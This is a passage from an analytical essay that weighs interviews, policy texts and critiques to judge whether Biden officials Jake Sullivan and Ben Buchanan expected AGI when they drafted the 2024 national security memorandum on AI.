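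The estimate may also have come from the industry. Buchanan said that in September 2024 Sullivan and two other senior White House officials met the heads of AI companies, along with chip makers, data centre builders and utilities, to discuss what was holding up construction. Companies that hope to sell a lot of AI will naturally forecast a large need for power. But Sullivan didn't attribute the figure to them, and he introduced the warning with "One thing is for certain".

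Sullivan could have said "tens" while believing that AI would plateau and spread, but since he also said "hundreds", he seems to have thought much larger or much more useful systems were plausible enough to prepare for. Preparing would have been fairly safe, because carmakers and factories could use some of the power if the AI demand never came. The "next few years" were the time available for building, and he didn't say what AI would be able to do by then.

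### Why frontier models?

If the aim had been only to keep up with China in using existing AI, the memorandum would probably have covered different technology. It concentrates on frontier models, although CSIS noted that older kinds of AI already had significant military and intelligence applications. Bresnick complained that the memorandum left out small models and the computing hardware on board drones, both of which had many uses.

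The Defense Department already had a separate drone programme, Replicator, and long experience with older kinds of AI, so the drafters may have concentrated on what was missing. But they were asking agencies to reorganise around a technology not yet proven in the field. That makes more sense if they expected the technology to improve, or at least expected people to find out soon how to use it.

### Does the rivalry itself assume powerful AI?

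Some early readers of the memorandum emphasized competition. Hanna Dohmen of CSET wrote that the rivalry between the United States and China "looms large as a backdrop" to it. She thought the memorandum was partly meant to stop China from gaining a military and economic advantage. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, wrote that the memorandum showed the administration took seriously the threat of losing "the global AI race". His main complaint was that American antitrust regulators might cause the United States to lose that race by breaking up its technology companies.

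Neither of them mentioned AGI. Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that had disputed Biden's claim that ten years would bring more change than the last fifty. Evidently, people could doubt that technology was speeding up and still want the government to hurry. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought Kamala Harris and Donald Trump agreed on the need to adopt AI and stay ahead of China.

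The reply to this reading is that nobody would put AI at the centre of a great-power rivalry unless they expected it to become very powerful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for the rivalry in those terms in 2024, arguing in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would give whoever had it "a decisive military advantage". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* contends that concern about AGI partly drove Biden's restrictions on selling chips to China, and cites an Axios report that his officials kept bringing up China in private. It argues that the logic of restricting China's chip supply "starts to unravel" if AGI isn't the goal of the race.

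Sullivan later accepted part of this. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) described eight possible futures, which differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence, how easily rivals can copy advances, and whether China is racing to the frontier. If AI reached superintelligence, they wrote, "even a narrow lead could prove decisive". If AI hit limits, they thought the stakes would be lower and adoption would deserve more attention than huge investments in the frontier. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, likewise thought AI's influence on geopolitics would depend on how far the technology advanced.

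The reply is right about how much the competition matters, as in the earlier calculation, where better models widened the gap. But it is wrong if it means that there would be no reason to hurry without the prospect of AGI. Buchanan recalled that in September 2022 Sullivan had wanted as large a lead as possible in computing, biology and clean energy. *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan 2026) extends the same concern to batteries, an industry in which China had pulled ahead and where the case for urgency does not depend on superintelligence.

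The chip restrictions of October 2022 are a harder case than adoption because they were such a large step. The administration's written justification at the time was mostly about China's military and weapons of mass destruction. According to CSIS, some allies thought this didn't fully explain reversing 25 years of trade policy, and the memorandum finally added the missing reason, the strategic importance of frontier AI. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the restrictions "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", since the same chips help with nuclear weapons and code-breaking. That may well be true, but it defends the policy without settling why officials wanted it. When Gregory Allen asked Buchanan whether frontier AI had been on his mind in 2022, he declined to speak for his colleagues and said only that he had been convinced of its importance to national security "for a while".

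The Trump administration provides some evidence that concern about competition with China is separate from the expectation that AGI is near. According to Transformer, Trump's officials kept the language of a race with China, but several of them rejected the idea that AGI was close. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called it "a distraction". The officials still wanted government agencies to adopt AI quickly, but some were much more willing than Biden's officials to let China buy American chips. The comparison is imperfect because Trump's advisers disagreed about AGI and chip companies were lobbying hard for looser rules.

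## What officials said afterwards about their expectations

Rivalry with China explains most of the urgency in the 2024 texts, but officials who cited it may also have been expecting AGI. Interviewers have since asked two of the people behind the memorandum, more or less directly, whether they were. Jake Sullivan has remained as uncertain as he said he was in October 2024. Ben Buchanan declined to discuss AGI in December 2024 but gave a forecast in March 2025.

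### Sullivan's last weeks in office

In December 2024 Sullivan talked at length in New York with the political scientist Ian Bremmer. According to the transcript (White House, 2024), they discussed AI mostly at the end, after the Middle East, China and Russia. Bremmer asked about tensions between the AI companies and the government, and what concerned Sullivan most "for the next couple of years". The question gave Sullivan a clear opportunity to raise AGI if he expected it in that time. He answered that small companies had to be able to compete with large ones, and that the most advanced AI should stay in the United States while other countries used American technology. Later he said he was nervous about whether the country could add clean energy fast enough to power the computing. He gave no date for any AI capability.

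This is weak evidence that AGI wasn't on his mind, because Bremmer had asked about companies and most of the evening was about foreign policy.

On January 13, 2025, a week before Sullivan left office, a White House reporter asked him to name the greatest threat facing the next administration. He set aside China and Russia as the easy answers and chose AI, citing the "breathtaking speed" at which it "is going to transform" the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). In his opening statement, published in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2025), he had listed the Houthis, ISIS, North Korea and Chinese cyberattacks among the continuing dangers, and had mentioned AI only as a field in which the rest of the world envied America.

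Sullivan's wording, "is going to", is firm, but he named no capability and no year. Although the reporter had asked about the incoming administration, Sullivan didn't say anything would happen by January 2029. He probably didn't expect progress to stall soon, since he spoke of breathtaking speed. His answer is closer to the fast forecast than his October speech was.

### The Axios interview

Sullivan's most alarming statements appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column based on a phone call he made with three days left in the job. Many of the alarming words aren't in quotation marks, so they may be the columnists' rather than his.

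| Subject | Sullivan's quoted words | The columnists' wording |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | Failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative" | "The next few years" will determine whether AI leads to catastrophe |
| How powerful AI is | "Sheer capability in the hands of a private actor" | "Potentially God-like powers" |
| Comparison with people | None | "Many believe" it will be smarter and more capable than humans |
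| Pace | None | Progress is "pulsing in months, not years" |
| His outlook | "I personally am not an AI doomer" | He believes "this can be done well" |

The Axios columnists may have paraphrased Sullivan fairly. He had said in October that AI systems were advancing every few months, which makes their line about the pace plausible, and they added "he says" to the sentence about God-like powers. The headline puts "catastrophic" in quotation marks, but the column doesn't quote him using the word. Everything in the column that resembles a forecast of AGI, including its only time limit, is in Axios's words. Sullivan himself listed three dangers, all introduced with "could": very lethal weapons in many more hands, massive disruption of jobs, and misinformation. Only the job disruption might require something close to AGI.

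The columnists also wrote that their private conversations with Biden's senior officials always "came back to China". By their account, the officials had calculated every move and every risk to keep China from getting ahead in AI. The columnists summarized the officials' view as "Nothing else matters" and didn't name any of them. If this is accurate, it supports the view that competition was behind the urgency. But Axios didn't report how capable these officials expected AI to become, and an official who thought AGI was two years away would have had even more reason to talk about China.

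### Buchanan's forecast

On March 4, 2025, six weeks after Biden left office, the New York Times published Ezra Klein's interview with Buchanan under the title *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Buchanan disliked the term AGI, but he expected extraordinarily capable systems that would fit the term to arrive within a couple of years, and probably during Donald Trump's presidency.

None of the 2024 texts contains a timeline claim like this one, with both a capability and a latest date, January 20, 2029. It is Buchanan's own view, hedged only by "probably". Others repeated it less precisely. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* summarised him as expecting "transformative AI" before the end of the decade, which is a looser category with a deadline at least eleven months later.

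The interview's title, however, is much stronger than the forecast. Buchanan was making a prediction, which doesn't justify the word "knows", and he was only one former adviser. One reader objected on an online forum that "the government" is too large and diffuse to know anything much more complicated than a few headlines. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blamed the interviewer instead. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, he wrote that Klein was too sure AGI was imminent, but agreed that it would matter a great deal when it came.

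Buchanan's deadline is still two years off. It seemed bold in March 2025 but now seems fairly cautious compared with the recent superintelligence forecasts that Croxton reported.

Another of Buchanan's remarks matters more than the forecast for interpreting the 2024 texts. He told Klein, "We were building a foundation for something that was coming," and added that it would not arrive during their time in office and that the next team would have to deal with it. The forecast reflects his view in March 2025, but here he used "we" and was describing what he and his colleagues thought while they were still in government.

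The remark is less specific than it first appears. By October 2024 Biden's term had only three months left, so almost anyone would have agreed that AGI wouldn't arrive before it ended. "Something that was coming" could also mean anything from AGI to the much better chatbots of 2026. He evidently meant the very powerful systems that he and Klein had been discussing. But he was describing the purpose of the administration's work after the fact, in a conversation that Klein had framed around AGI.

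Klein then asked why the administration had done so little if the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away. Almost everything it had asked of the companies was voluntary. Buchanan replied that one could "draw the lines on the graph", conclude that the technology was coming soon, and still not have a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He said that chip controls were worth having early in any case, and that the next administration could make use of the AI Safety Institute.

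That position is coherent, and it means the modest scale of Biden's orders can't prove that his advisers expected modest progress. An official who expected AGI by 2028 but didn't know how to respond might have ordered tests and reports, much like an official who expected a plateau.

### Sullivan after leaving office

In August 2025, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, host Nathan Labenz asked Sullivan how "AGI pilled" he was, meaning how soon he expected very powerful AI and how powerful he thought it would be. Sullivan called transformative AI within the next couple of years a "distinct possibility" that governments had to plan for. He did not think it was inevitable, or certain to arrive by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because "super smart people" disagreed about it. "I took it very seriously when I was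 national security adviser," he said.

Sullivan had named almost the same years in his October speech without linking them to any capability. Ten months later he linked them to AGI, saying that it might or might not have arrived by those years. If he already had AGI in mind when he wrote the speech, he was treating its arrival by those years as a possibility.

He said he had shared *AI 2027* with a great many people and called some of them to ask how accurate it was. The scenario describes AI research speeding itself up until it produces superintelligence. Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, and others said it was less so. He wouldn't rule it out. But he admitted that he had a hard time with ideas such as AI that keeps improving itself, and he found the existential questions "too imponderable at the moment". He preferred to work on concrete problems such as cyberattacks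 and lost jobs.

Sullivan described the memorandum as a response to slow adoption, although Labenz had asked about AGI first and he could easily have presented it as preparation for AGI. He said America led at the frontier but was "behind the curve" in using AI for national security and had to move faster. Sullivan oversaw the drafting, and his account matches the reading that the memorandum's urgency comes from competition.

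Sullivan's position had changed little by February 2026, when he discussed his article on eight possible futures for AI on CNN's *Amanpour* (2026). The interviewer, Walter Isaacson, described the future in which AGI is close and the loser of the race can't catch up as "maybe the most likely" one. Sullivan didn't repeat that assessment. He again attributed the forecast to others, saying that many people, including the heads of major American AI laboratories, would say "this is the world we're living in". Isaacson also asked about robots and other physical AI. Researchers disagreed about whether language models could lead to them or whether the field needed models of the physical world. Sullivan said he was in no position to judge "between brilliant people on two sides of that debate" and wanted the country to bet on both approaches.

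At Harvard in October 2026, he estimated the American lead over China in frontier AI at about six months and warned against sacrificing safety to extend it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). That estimate compares the two countries and does not indicate how close either is to AGI.

### Buchanan's account of the White House years

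Buchanan gave a more detailed account in the ChinaTalk interview, recorded in late 2025. He said he became convinced that AI would matter enormously, and that computing power was the key to it, between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out the scaling laws and OpenAI released GPT-3. In 2020 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy should pay less attention to data and more to computing power. In the interview, he said he saw no sign of a slowdown and cited AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a faster way to do a calculation central to training AI.

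But he also said that "the tech wasn't there" in 2023 and 2024, when he and his colleagues were doing much of their work. He was explaining why they had only begun to consider how AI might change the organisation of the intelligence agencies. His next sentence, about skating to where the puck is going, suggests that they had foreseen what was coming but couldn't yet plan around it, though the remark could also mean that they hadn't foreseen it. He still regarded "just how good AI is going to get and when" as one of the most important open questions, so he was evidently never certain of the forecast he gave Klein.

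### From later words to earlier beliefs

These statements may reflect what officials already expected in 2024, since the same people were speaking and Buchanan made his forecast only about four months after the memorandum. People don't usually form a view of the next few years that quickly.

How strong this evidence is depends on how likely Buchanan was to change his mind between October and March. Suppose someone starts out thinking there was a 50% chance that he already expected AGI by early 2029 when Biden signed the memorandum in October. If he did, there was perhaps a 90% chance that he would say so to Klein in March. If he didn't, there might have been a 30% chance that he would adopt that view by March and say so. The interview then raises the probability that he held the view in October to 75%, since 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If the 30% chance was only 10%, the probability rises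 to 90%.

Those four months were unusually eventful, which favours the higher figure for a conversion. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1, its first model trained to reason through a problem before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival reasoning model in January 2025. According to the Axios column, Sullivan warned that AI progress "routinely exceeds projections". If he believed that, his own projections had presumably been too slow at some point.

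Both men also gained experience with AI tools after leaving office. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that for practically his whole time at the White House, the tools weren't available on government computers, even unclassified ones. Sullivan told Labenz that he had become an avid user, but that in office he had used them much less and relied partly on demonstrations. Anyone who starts using a good model every day may revise their expectations and find it hard to remember exactly what they expected before.

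However, Buchanan had already expressed confidence in scaling in 2020, so his views had to change less than most people's for him to expect AGI soon. By October 2024 he probably did lean towards expecting it within the decade. Sullivan described two camps of experts in October 2024 and sided with neither. He was still doing so in February 2026, after more than a year of rapid progress, so he was very likely uncertain in 2024 too.

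Former officials have reasons to slant their accounts of what they expected. Someone who foresaw a revolution looks wise, and Buchanan said he was proud that the administration had taken some of its biggest steps "before the whole world woke up". He was writing a book about AI, and he disclosed that he advised Anthropic and other companies. Sullivan was leaving for a career in which he hoped to keep working on AI. Officials also have some reason to understate their expectations, because one who admits that he expected AGI has to face Klein's question about why he did so little. I expect the motive to claim foresight to be stronger in a friendly interview, but Buchanan's 2020 article and Sullivan's speech suggest that it does not entirely explain either man's account.

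The larger difficulty is inferring the administration's expectations from Buchanan's. He described a "small group" of colleagues who arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power mattered, when few others in government cared. He praised three leaders in the intelligence agencies by name for understanding the technology, which suggests that others didn't. When he made an argument in one meeting, someone replied that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but the people in the room were dealing with practice.

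Sullivan opened his October speech, published by the American Presidency Project as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by thanking the staff of the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies for producing the memorandum. The agreed text says only that AI "may continue" to become more powerful. If Buchanan expected AGI by 2029, then either his colleagues didn't share his expectation or he saw no need to include it.

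### Does talk of AGI serve the companies?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects to how Klein and Buchanan both talked about AGI. It argues that AGI gives choices a "veneer of inevitability". It says constantly promising AGI helps companies attract investment and gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing systems do. It cites the Klein interview as evidence that the US government under both Biden and Trump acted as the companies' "chief enabler" in a race to AGI.

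The institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative as a precedent. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it in the 1980s, driven by fear of Japan and promises of broadly capable machines, and got very little in return. The institute also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

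The best reply is that a forecast can be convenient for the companies and still be correct. The evidence since 2025 has mostly supported Buchanan's view. The institute dismissed FrontierMath as a test of a very narrow ability to answer closed questions, but AI has since gone from nearly solving that test to proving conjectures that no mathematician had been able to prove. Sullivan also explicitly denied that AGI was inevitable.

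The charge of enabling is harder to dismiss. Buchanan defended the requirement that companies share their safety test results by citing one chief executive's estimate that it took about one employee-day a year. That is a poor answer to the AI Now Institute, though a good one to anyone who found Biden's rules oppressive, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who called his talks with the administration "absolutely horrifying".

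The objection also points to a weakness in using officials' expectations as evidence about AGI. Sullivan consulted sceptics as well as the heads of the laboratories, but if an official expects AGI partly because Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told him to, his view adds little evidence beyond theirs. Nothing Sullivan or Buchanan has said in these interviews shows that the government reached the same conclusion on its own, although Klein's title suggests that it did.

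### Records that could settle it

The officials have mentioned several kinds of documents that would be better evidence than their memories. Sullivan told CNN that his staff sent him regular memos about DeepSeek for well over a year before its breakthrough. Staff who wrote that often about one Chinese company may well have also written to him about when AGI would arrive. A memo from before October 24, 2024 that gave an expected date and a probability would show what his staff were telling him, and his notes on it might show what he believed.

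At the January briefing he said that a rule on AI chip exports had taken most of a year, with "many principals' meetings" and conversations with the president. Principals are the cabinet-level members of the National Security Council. The summaries of those meetings should show whether anyone argued for the rule by saying that AGI was near, and whether anyone disagreed.

Drafts would be the most useful evidence about the memorandum itself. If an early version of section 1(e) said that AI "will" become more powerful and an agency had it changed to "may", the mild wording was a compromise. If it said "may" from the start, the drafters were probably being careful. The classified annex could also help.

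Records of what Biden's advisers expected are unlikely to become public soon. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin requesting his White House records in January 2030, five years after he left office and after Buchanan's deadline. Biden could restrict confidential advice for up to 12 years, and classified papers may take longer.
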